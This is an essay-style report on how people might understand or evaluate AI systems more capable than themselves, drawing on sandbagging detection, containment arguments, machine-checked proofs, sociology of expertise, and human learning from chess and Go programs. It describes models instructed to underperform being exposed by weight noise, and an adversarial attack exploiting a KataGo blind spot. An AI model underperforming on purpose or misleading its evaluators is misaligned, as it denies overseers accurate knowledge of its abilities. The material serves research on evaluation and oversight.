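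A system that can tell things apart also can't necessarily solve problems. A program that copies its input back passes the test perfectly and may be unable to solve anything. The theorem shows that a more discerning subject could behave like a less discerning one, but not that it would know how. It would need an accurate picture of how the observer sees things, and the theorem doesn't show how often real systems have one.

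Mahran acknowledges that researchers already regarded tests as setting only a lower limit on what a system can do. The same is true of tests on people, since no examination can prove that a silent candidate knows no French. Psychologists still reach reasonable conclusions about what people can't do, partly because they can give people a reason to succeed. If candidates lose a prize they badly want by staying silent, their silence is good evidence that they don't know the language. The same reasoning would work on an AI system whose aims the observer knew, but those aims are usually in doubt. The theorem rules out certainty from behaviour alone, but not this weaker kind of evidence.

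Adding observers helps if they see different things. Suppose a second observer reads only the reasoning. Together, the two can distinguish all four solutions, so a cooperative subject can now show that it reads the reasoning, which the first observer couldn't have established alone. Ten more observers who read only answers would have added nothing. But a subject that keeps replying as before now fails on the flawed solutions, just as a subject that can't read the reasoning would, so even the joint test can't separate unwillingness from inability.

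Observers can learn more if they have access to the inside of the system. A probe, a simple model trained to read particular information from the system's internal states, can show that the system draws a distinction its replies don't reveal. If the probe finds nothing, the system may still draw the distinction in a form the probe doesn't pick up. Observers can also alter the system. Mahran cites experiments in which Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' connection strengths. Models doing their best got worse as the noise increased, but models instructed to underperform improved in all 17 combinations of model and test. Adding noise produces a slightly different system, so the result is compatible with the theorem. It also gives observers evidence about ability that they might never have obtained by questioning the unaltered system.

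### Claims that superintelligence is beyond analysis

Some writers draw a broader conclusion from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that strictly containing a superintelligent system would require simulating it, and that this is impossible in theory as well as in practice. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, partly because of limits on computation.

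The argument about containment rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A program could carry out some calculation and do something harmful if the calculation ever finishes. A method that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would also reveal whether any given calculation finishes, so Turing's proof rules it out. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They reason that people would need this impossible method to contain it.

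Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program will stop, but people may still be able to analyse a particular program completely. Mathematicians can write a short program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis. For decades nobody knew whether it would stop, but Alpöge's proof showed that it won't.

That program is also very simple, so the limit Turing found has little to do with intelligence. The ability to run any program doesn't make a machine unknowable either. A laptop can run any program, memory permitting, and people can still say what it will do when it runs a calculator. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, and its operator can cap the number of pieces, which guarantees that it will stop. Anyone with a copy can find out what it would say to a given prompt by running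 it. The main obstacle is practical, since there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

The theorem matters more for agents that write programs and run them. No automatic checker could correctly sort all such programs into safe and unsafe. A checker could still approve the programs it can show are safe and reject the rest, but it would also reject some harmless ones.

### Proofs certified before anyone understood them

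Lean, the language whose checker verified Alpöge's proof, does not need interactive questioning because the checker goes through every step, but it still requires an exact question. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies ran an unusually large test of this kind of checking.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI described the collection as raw research data.

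OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two more depended on. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven of them notable and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

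Even a Lean proof proves only the formal statement at the top of the file. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match is easier for some results than for others. One paper claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a specialist can inspect it quickly.

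In the Navier–Stokes case, a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result didn't match the written proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the result was true might have been studying a different argument from the one Lean had checked. Social scientists face the same risk when they accept a subject's account of its own reasoning because its answer was right.

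The papers meant to be readable were often difficult to follow. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that a senior colleague tried reading the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Infobae quoted Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissing some of the papers as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he saw cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician, thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

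The collection is a poor basis for measuring the model's ability. Leech and colleagues put the model's claimed success rate at 9% (372 of about 4,000 problems) and noted that OpenAI had released prompts for only ten results. Sutherland wanted the company to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. An observer who sees only successes can establish a minimum for the model's ability but has little evidence of its limits.

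Later that month OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the physicists had checked whether the statement in the Lean code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

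The checks on Alpöge's proof were more public. The volunteers who certified it report four checks in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof. Two independent tools found that the theorem proved was exactly the one stated. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted every step, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have let an error through.

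People had started to make the proof more manageable within days. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reported that one team had cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. But 76,000 lines of code are still far from an explanation. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof was too long and rough to tell whether it contained the new ideas that mathematicians hoped for.

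Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, calls the general danger the legibility problem. *The Legibility Problem* defines it as the risk that scientific knowledge produced by AI becomes incompatible with human understanding because it uses concepts that don't correspond to ours. The problem concerns what AI systems produce and is separate from the question of what happens inside them.

Carter claims that people can't use a discovery they can't interpret. His own example, the diabetes drug metformin, counts against the strong form of this claim. Millions of people have taken the drug in over 70 years of use. Trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Carter replies in effect that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, and that a system working alone might leave no such record. That difference is real, but a trial would measure the effect of a drug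 the system discovered just as well. The lack of an explanation matters more when someone wants to know which untested patients the drug might harm.

His remedy is a "translation layer", software that would turn AI findings into terms human scientists can use. Hansen's discovery shows that a readable translation can still describe a different argument from the one the machine checked. Mathematicians could test for this by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions, using the translated argument to predict which step of the Lean proof will then fail, and running the checker to see whether it does.

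## Researchers who study experts and institutions beyond their own competence

Sociologists of science often study people whose technical arguments they can't judge. For more than four decades, Harry Collins of Cardiff University studied physicists searching for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) admits that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

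### Decades among the physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, when Joseph Weber claimed to have detected the waves with metal bars and other physicists disputed it. Collins visited laboratories and interviewed eight scientists that year and fourteen more in 1975 and 1976. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he attended nearly every conference and workshop in the field and spent more time with these physicists than with other sociologists. He learned to talk physics with them over coffee and dinner. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialist field's language and reasoning without the ability to do its work. He thought that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects were in a similar position.

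*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves with laser beams four kilometres long. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the project needed more research on noise in its 40-metre prototype before it could build the large machines with confidence. Collins put Spero's case to Barish, who answered that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the longer beams would supply the remaining sensitivity.

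Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It hadn't. He then asked whether the new arrangement might bring new noise. Barish said "Of course," though he expected only engineering problems. Collins later challenged his readers to think of his question before they read it, as a test of whether they knew as much as he did. He also conceded that "nothing turns on what I think", since Barish had to make the decision and answer for it.

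### Passing as a physicist

A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions to test Collins's understanding of the field. Collins and a second physicist each answered them. Nine other specialists read the two unlabeled sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

Collins and Evans acknowledge that the test had limits. The organisers banned mathematical questions, asked nothing personal and edited the answers to hide differences in style. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World reviewer objected that the ban removed something central to physics, and that a physicist from another field would referee a paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

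In 2015 Collins took a longer test that bears on this objection. Three specialists also answered its eight questions, as did three physicists in the same department who worked on other topics and two social scientists who knew his research. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 specialists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's research | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
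|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the other physicists. This counts somewhat against the reviewer's claim about refereeing, but the groups were tiny and the questions required explanations rather than calculations. The last column is more worrying for outside observers, because markers with no background in the field gave everyone about the same score.

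Collins had also begun to lose his expertise. Ten years earlier, the correct answer to why a future detector should go underground had been changes in the density of the air. Specialists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins had missed the change, so he gave the old answer and thought the physicists had all got the question wrong.

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, describe similar tests on other groups. Blind people had a pass rate of 86% when posing as sighted, while sighted people posing as blind had a pass rate of only 13%. The team usually defines the pass rate as 100% when judges are wrong as often as they are right, and 0% when they are always right. On that scale, ignoring "don't know" answers, 86% means judges guessed correctly about 57% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap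 to exposure, since blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives but sighted people rarely hear blind people talk among themselves.

The team has since run hundreds of games in which, for example, men pretend to be women or straight men pretend to be gay. Members of the imitated group write the questions and judge the answers, so the researchers don't need to know a culture themselves to measure how well outsiders understand it. To test people who claim to understand a superhuman system this way, the researchers would need other AI systems as judges.

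### Explaining agreement without doing the physics

Collins's best-known explanation, the experimenter's regress, came from the dispute over Weber. Physicists could tell whether a detector worked only by checking whether it found the waves that were there, but they needed a working detector to know whether any were there. According to the summary in *Annotated bibliography* (2023), Collins thought there was usually no rational way out of this circle, so scientists fall back on rules of thumb, rhetoric and compulsion.

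Collins could study why physicists came to believe something without settling the physics himself. He holds, in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, that an explanation of why scientists came to believe something should not appeal to what is actually true.

In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old detections to bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, but Collins asked around the community and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost so much credibility that the others ignored him. If that explanation is right, physicists would have read the same paper had a trusted colleague written it. A researcher who couldn't judge the paper's contents could still test this by circulating one manuscript under different names.

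The method did less well when LIGO detected a gravitational wave in September 2015. Bruce Allen, a physicist whose group included the two researchers who first spotted the signal, reviewed *Gravity's Kiss*, Collins's book about the discovery. Allen (2017) credits Collins with a good understanding of the science but argues that he missed why the physicists were convinced that the signal was real. They had spent two decades building the detectors, hunting down noise and writing the analysis programs, experience that Collins lacked. Allen adds that Collins had spent his life preparing for a debate that never happened, because the signal was so clear.

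This is a serious objection to the rule. An observer who ignores whether the evidence was good will struggle to explain why physicists disputed Weber's result and quickly accepted LIGO's. Collins could report that the later signal looked strong to the physicists, but he had to take their word for it. He once tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself and got into another heated argument with them. He later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

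### Studying people who can refuse

Collins's physicists knew more than he did, but they had little power over him. In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to study the powerful as well as the poor. Nader recalls that the book containing her essay received mixed reviews, though anthropologists now examine power at every level.

The usual difficulty is access. A bank or ministry can turn a researcher away, or let in one it expects to be sympathetic and choose which meetings they see. Researchers who study AI agents depend on companies in the same way. Funding can also give companies influence over research. The political scientist Henry Farrell warns that AI companies are offering social scientists large sums while the American government cuts their funding. In *How should social science think about AI?* (2026), he suspects that the companies want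 help making AI more acceptable to the public. Being welcomed can also soften a researcher's criticism, as it may have done for Collins, who came to like the physicists and their project.

Interviews with powerful or expert people fail in another way, because such people are used to being questioned and an interviewer who knows less can't tell a complete answer from a smooth one. Without years of preparation, Collins would have had to stop at Barish's first reply. Interviewers also misread tone. One of the physicists, writing in Physics World's *Shadowed by a sociologist* (2005), complained that Collins had described "energetic" meetings as "heated". He also regretted some of what he had let Collins record, having found it easy to forget that the recorder was running. Long familiarity therefore reduces reactivity, the change in behaviour that comes from being studied, but it can't have this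 effect on a language model that starts every conversation afresh.

Documents can be incomplete, though they don't react to the researcher. Collins described dozens of emails a day about the 2015 signal. Allen estimates that the real number was about a hundred times higher, and says much of the work happened in calls and meetings. Collins reported that the physicists added a calculation to their paper in mid-January 2016 and settled the controversy over it within two days. According to Allen, the calculation had been in the draft since mid-November, and the physicists argued about it for two months. Collins also had not interviewed any of the six people who coordinated the paper.

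Even a complete set of emails is hard to interpret without knowing the people who wrote them. The messages Collins saved from the first two days came from 45 people, and he knew only 20 of them even roughly. He reckoned that a few years earlier he would have known 40, along with their rivalries and how seriously to take each person.

Playing informants against one another, as Collins did with Spero and Barish, can bring out weaknesses that they would not volunteer. The method fails when informants share a mistake or have agreed on a story, and a disaffected informant may exaggerate. Even when it works, the observer still has to decide whom to believe.

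### Choosing between two experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and he described five kinds of evidence the novice could use. Members of the US Congress faced such a choice in 1992, when the physicist Joseph Weber wrote to his representatives about detectors for gravitational waves. He argued that, according to his new theory, metal bars were so sensitive that the much more expensive laser detectors were a waste of money.

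A novice listening to two experts argue can't judge the technical premises but may notice that one answers every objection and the other doesn't. But a skilled debater can do this while being wrong. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built such a debater. They gave customised versions of ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-5.1, ten fringe physics papers each and told them to treat the papers as authoritative. The answers were fluent and detailed, but physicists typically scored them 0 or 1 out of ten, compared with 7 to 9 for the ordinary version. The researchers expected the fringe answers to convince non-specialists but did not test this.

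Novices can also ask what other experts think, and in Weber's case almost all of them disagreed with him. Goldman warned that agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Disciples who repeat a guru's view add no evidence for it, and a thousand copies of one AI model add little for the same reason.

A novice who relies on credentials still has to decide whether to trust whoever awarded them, and both sides may have good ones. Weber, for example, had founded the field. Evidence of bias helps when only one side has something to gain, but Weber had a reputation to restore and LIGO's supporters had a large budget to defend.

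Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Weber's record was poor, since other physicists had failed to reproduce his detections. But an expert with a good record on one kind of problem may not do as well on another, and many expert claims never lead to a result that a novice can see.

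Collins concluded that outside decision-makers have to rely on mainstream scientific institutions. That advice cannot be followed when an AI system exceeds every human expert, because there is no human mainstream to consult. Researchers have since tested how well weaker judges choose between stronger AI systems.

### Markets, firms and states

Social scientists also study groups, such as the buyers and sellers in a market, that together respond to more information than any researcher has. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek used the market for tin as an example. If a mine fails, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and buyers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

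Economists can nevertheless explain what happens. They can say that if a government had frozen the price, users would have carried on as before and tin would have run short. But they can't beat the market by reliably predicting tomorrow's price, because if traders knew the price would rise tomorrow, they would buy today and it would rise today instead.

The economist Glen Weyl, who works at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things no person can do alone. He presented AI as another way to map and extend human relationships. He also discussed Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production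 process. Factories couldn't teach every worker everything about making a car, but a worker who knew the relevant part of the process could improve it.

Farrell reaches a similar position in a *Science* article with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argued that large AI models are social and cultural technologies, and should be compared with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with individual minds. Farrell describes AI as the latest in a series of shocks during a long industrial revolution. The social sciences grew out of attempts to understand the first of those shocks, and he wants them to help make sense of AI too. He thinks they are badly placed to do so now, because they need funding that doesn't come from AI companies and more useful approaches to the subject.

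Studying AI as a social technology avoids much of the difficulty of studying a superior mind. A researcher can find out who uses a model, who profits from it and whose work it displaces without following its reasoning. But an account of AI's place in society won't explain a particular act, such as why Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Historians of printing don't face this problem, because a press doesn't choose the words it prints.

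Success in studying markets also doesn't show that people could understand a superhuman mind. Institutions are made of people, so researchers can draw on their own experience to understand them. An economist expects buyers to use less tin when its price rises partly because the economist would do the same. A historian can break down a government's decision into memos and meetings, each of which made sense to somebody. The working parts of a neural network are numbers, and researchers can't imagine themselves in a number's place. A large group of AI agents is closer to an institution, since its members exchange messages that people can read, but an observer may not be able to follow even one member's reasoning.

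### How far the comparison with AI holds

Collins learned physics by talking to physicists, so language is important to his account. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. In a passage that Collins and Evans quote, Collins says this is because most of the lion's friends have the bodies and interests of lions. He thinks a talking cub raised among humans could learn to discuss chairs as we do, even though its legs are not suited to sitting on them.

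A language model trained on human writing looks rather like the cub. Collins disagrees, because he thinks a computer can't be socialised. He and his colleagues argue that language models lack the face-to-face contact that teaches experts what not to read. They asked several models to write up an invented LIGO detection involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun and a black hole a thousand times as heavy. Only one or two noticed that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair, though stronger models may do better.

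Whoever is right about the cub, the tests on blind and sighted people suggest that language models are better placed to understand people than people are to understand AI agents, because the models have read an enormous amount of what people write and people have read very little of what agents write to each other. Agents that dealt mainly with other agents might come to resemble lions that live among lions.

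Shared human nature helped Collins. When he told one physicist that an argument in an email seemed very weird, the physicist agreed but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had sent it. Collins realised that he didn't know the sender well enough to understand this remark, but he knew it referred to something like a reputation, a grudge or a habit of mind. Someone observing a strange intelligence may not even know what kind of thing they are missing.

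The speed at which models change is a further difficulty. Collins needed about ten years to acquire his expertise, and it went out of date within another ten, whereas a company can replace a model in months. However, a saved copy of a model doesn't change, so an observer who is allowed to keep one can study it for as long as they like, though its successors may behave differently by then.

The physicists also had reasons to make themselves understood, because they had to convince each other, journal editors and the agencies that paid for the detectors. When Collins got something wrong, Allen said so in print. An AI system trained to be helpful will answer questions more patiently than any physicist, although one whose aims conflict with its observer's may mislead. Allen could correct Collins because he remembered taking part in the two months of argument that Collins had missed. Even a helpful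 system can't correct its observer in that way if it keeps no record of how it reached an answer.

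## What chess and Go players learned from stronger machines

An endgame tablebase is a computed database that gives perfect play for every chess position with a small number of pieces. Anyone with a copy can look up any of these positions. People have had complete access to this stronger player for decades, but access alone has not been enough to understand it.

### Perfect play that anyone could look up

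One of the first tablebases covered king and queen against king and rook, which players thought was an easy win for the side with the queen. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a tournament in New Jersey where Ken Thompson, the computer scientist who built the database, and his friends challenged top players to prove it. The players would say, "But that is quite easy," and then fail repeatedly.

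Thompson's program generated every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million, and marked the ones that were already checkmate. It then worked backwards. If the queen's side could move straight into a checkmate, the program marked the position as a win in one. If every move by the rook's side led to a position already marked as a win for the queen, it marked that position as lost for the rook's side. It repeated these steps until it could mark no more positions. ChessBase gives the longest win as 61 moves, which seems to count both players' moves, so the player with the queen never needs more than 31.

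Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, played two games against the database in 1978. The rules of chess let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*, Browne conceded the first game as a draw after 45 moves. He prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, according to Rubery's *MARK RUBERY CHESS*. That was at least 19 moves slower than perfect play, but he had plainly learned something. DavidMMIX points out that Browne used the same device repeatedly in the last 16 moves. He kept reaching positions in which the defender would have been safe if it could have passed, but any move weakened its position.

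People also named the defender's methods. Rubery describes a position that the grandmaster John Nunn called a "third-rank defence", which is especially hard to break down in practice. A player who knows the name can recognise the pattern and prepare for it without memorising any part of the database.

The ending of two bishops against a knight proved harder. Since the nineteenth century, chess books had held that the knight's side could draw by building a fortress near a corner. In 1983 Thompson's next database showed that the bishops generally win if nobody claims a draw after fifty moves. John Roycroft, a leading endgame expert, then tried to master the ending by studying the database's play and practising against it. He worked out parts of the winning method but never learned to win reliably.

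The British AI researcher Donald Michie explained such failures by comparing how much memory and calculation different methods need. A tablebase needs a huge memory and almost no calculation. A program that stored only the rules of chess and searched dozens of moves ahead would need little memory and a huge amount of calculation. People can't do either, so they rely on a moderate number of remembered patterns and a little calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of methods people can follow. He worried that programs outside this window might run power stations or air traffic, because the operators could not follow what the programs were doing. He wanted engineers to build programs inside the window, even if that made them less efficient.

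Larger tablebases contained play much further beyond human understanding. In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed an ending with rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side sometimes needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture or checkmate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a win of this kind and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

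The tablebase is easy to explain. In a lost position, it picks the move that delays defeat the longest. This rule correctly predicts its move in any position, including one where an observer has shifted a piece. By this report's definition, the rule is a complete explanation of the program. But it didn't help Browne at the board, because it didn't show why one rook move delayed defeat longer than another. He needed a feature of the position that he could see and reason about, such as a threat or a square the rook had to guard.

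Players found features like that for queen against rook, but nobody has found any for the 243-move win, and there may be none. A long sequence of correct moves doesn't necessarily have a short description, so when people fail to explain how a perfect player plays, the reason may be the game itself rather than their own limits.

### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround more of the board than their opponent. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. The game has far too many positions for a tablebase. AlphaGo, the program that beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used neural networks and a search through possible future moves.

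AlphaGo's most famous move came in the second game. It pressed down on a stone from the fifth line, though players learn as children to do this only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who worked on the program, said in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) that players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The move turned out to be brilliant, and professionals now consider it reasonable.

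At first, professionals could only study the games AlphaGo had played. After a comparable program called Leela became publicly available in February 2017, they could enter any position and see which moves it rated best and how likely each was to win. An early paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), concluded that observing an AI's reasoning processes seems to improve people's decisions. In Go, this "reasoning" consists of moves and win percentages, so players still had to work out the reasons for the moves themselves.

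In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured what players gained. They collected 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose a move in the same position, then compared the two moves' chances of winning. If KataGo's move had a 54% chance of winning and the human's had 51%, the human's move scored 100 − (54 − 51), or 97.

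The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves, with larger gains among younger players.

Shin and colleagues also measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. The first novel move had been coming later and later as the stock of recorded games grew, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

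The paper's title suggests that novelty made the players better, but its figures support this only weakly. Before 2016, the novel move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After 2016, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which left novel moves still about 0.09 points worse. Professionals now lost little by playing novel moves, which is a real achievement, but playing them didn't improve the average move.

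The evidence suggests that the players learned more than the programs' exact moves. Their improvement remained when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had already left every recorded sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where they could no longer follow a memorised sequence.

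These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against more limited memorising. Much of Go happens in one corner at a time, and a player can use a good memorised corner pattern even when the full board position is new. The tests also removed only KataGo's top-ranked moves, so a player who had memorised its second-ranked move, or another program's top-ranked move, would still count as having thought for themselves.

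*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Korean army Go players who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is stronger evidence than a rise after a certain date, since anything else that changed for all Korean players around 2017 would have affected both groups.

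### A change that began too early

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in playing style, since players could have made better moves just by making fewer mistakes in the old style. They devised a measure of "strategic tension", or how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others, and applied it to professional games from 1980 to 2026.

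To calculate it, they use KataGo to predict who will end up owning each point on the board, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. They divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested areas of empty points. Then they place a stone at random and see how the predictions change. If the stone shifts the prediction for a group by 0.3 and for a nearby area by 0.2, they multiply the two shifts to get 0.06. They do this with five random stones and average the products. A large average, positive or negative, means that ownership of the group and ownership of the area are closely linked. They make each link weaker the farther apart the group and area are, and adjust it for how close the group is to capture and how large the area is.

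The result is a table of links between the groups and areas. The tension is the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows as the links get stronger and as more of them join up. If *n* groups or areas are all linked to one another with equal strength *w*, the eigenvalue is (*n* − 1)*w*, so two give a tension of *w* and five give 4*w*. When tension is high, a single stone can upset plans all over the board.

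Summing the average tension over the first 200 moves gives one figure for each four-year period, based on about 150 games. The figure was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Greater skill alone would not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Tension in beginners' games comes from tangled local fights, while professionals create it by keeping several distant parts of the board unsettled at once, as the programs do.

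The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, although the title credits AI. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the first programs to use a new search method, such as Crazy Stone. Those programs still needed a large head start to beat a professional, so it isn't obvious why professionals would have imitated them.

Other things were changing too. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes how people around the world began playing and teaching each other online in the early 1990s, and how digital archives let them study one another's games. Over the decades, tournaments also increased the bonus points that White receives for moving second. Black then has a larger deficit to make up and can't play as defensively, which might well raise the tension. The average would also rise if the tournaments in the sample came to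 include more players from countries with a more combative style, even if no player changed style. The study's design can't separate these causes. It has no group comparable to the Korean army players, which here would mean players without access to Crazy Stone in 2008.

AI may still account for the peak after 2016. The timing fits, and modern professionals' games resemble the programs' in the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. But the professionals handle the resulting complexity less well. In positions that either side could still win, they made serious errors on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of programs.

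Beheim studied 118,348 Go games played by people since 1600 and found that AI had a surprisingly small effect on the first two moves. Openings became slightly more varied after AlphaGo, and the mix changed quickly in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its earlier level within a few years. Variety had been lowest in 2012, before any program could beat the best professionals. By then, many small communities of players had merged into a few large ones. Beheim suspects that good ideas spread so fast in large networks that competing ideas disappear before anyone has developed them.

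AI made corner play in Go much more uniform. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted how often professionals used each standard pattern, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns together made up 8–13% of the total. After Leela's release, their share rose to 37%. One pattern that hardly anyone had played before reached 18.7%.

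Games could become more novel and more uniform at the same time because the studies count different things. If each of the four corners has five standard patterns, players can combine them in 625 ways (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), so they can reach a position that nobody has seen before using only familiar patterns.

The strongest tenth of professionals converged more than the weakest tenth. By 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of the strongest players' corner play and 52.6% of the weakest players'. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that top players understand the programs' suggestions better, since the programs can't explain them. It might equally mean that top players spend more time memorising. Professionals now play these patterns faster than they used to, as one would expect if they were playing from memory.

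The players themselves are divided about what they have learned. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, compares copying a program's moves to using an answer key, in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Those still playing often find it hard to say what the new principles are. Some of them may not be new at all. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games, rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, and then dropped some of them for its own. Human players had been partly right before any machine could tell them so, and had worked out reasons for those moves that still hold. For the moves that the machines added, they have better evidence that the moves work than they have reasons why. (Researchers later tried to extract such reasons directly from a chess program and teach them to grandmasters.)

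### A weakness that ordinary games concealed

Everyone in these studies learned from the programs' strengths. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, could use the copy's network to predict its replies, and was rewarded only for winning.

Their first attacker won through a quirk in the scoring rules, and Go players objected that it had not really outplayed anyone. A later attacker outplayed KataGo by luring it into building a chain of stones that closed into a ring, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo played elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until it was too late to save it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat it.

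Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. In early 2023 he used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. Going by Elo ratings, he should have had practically no chance. The ratings were an accurate summary of KataGo's results against opponents who played normally, none of whom had built this kind of trap.

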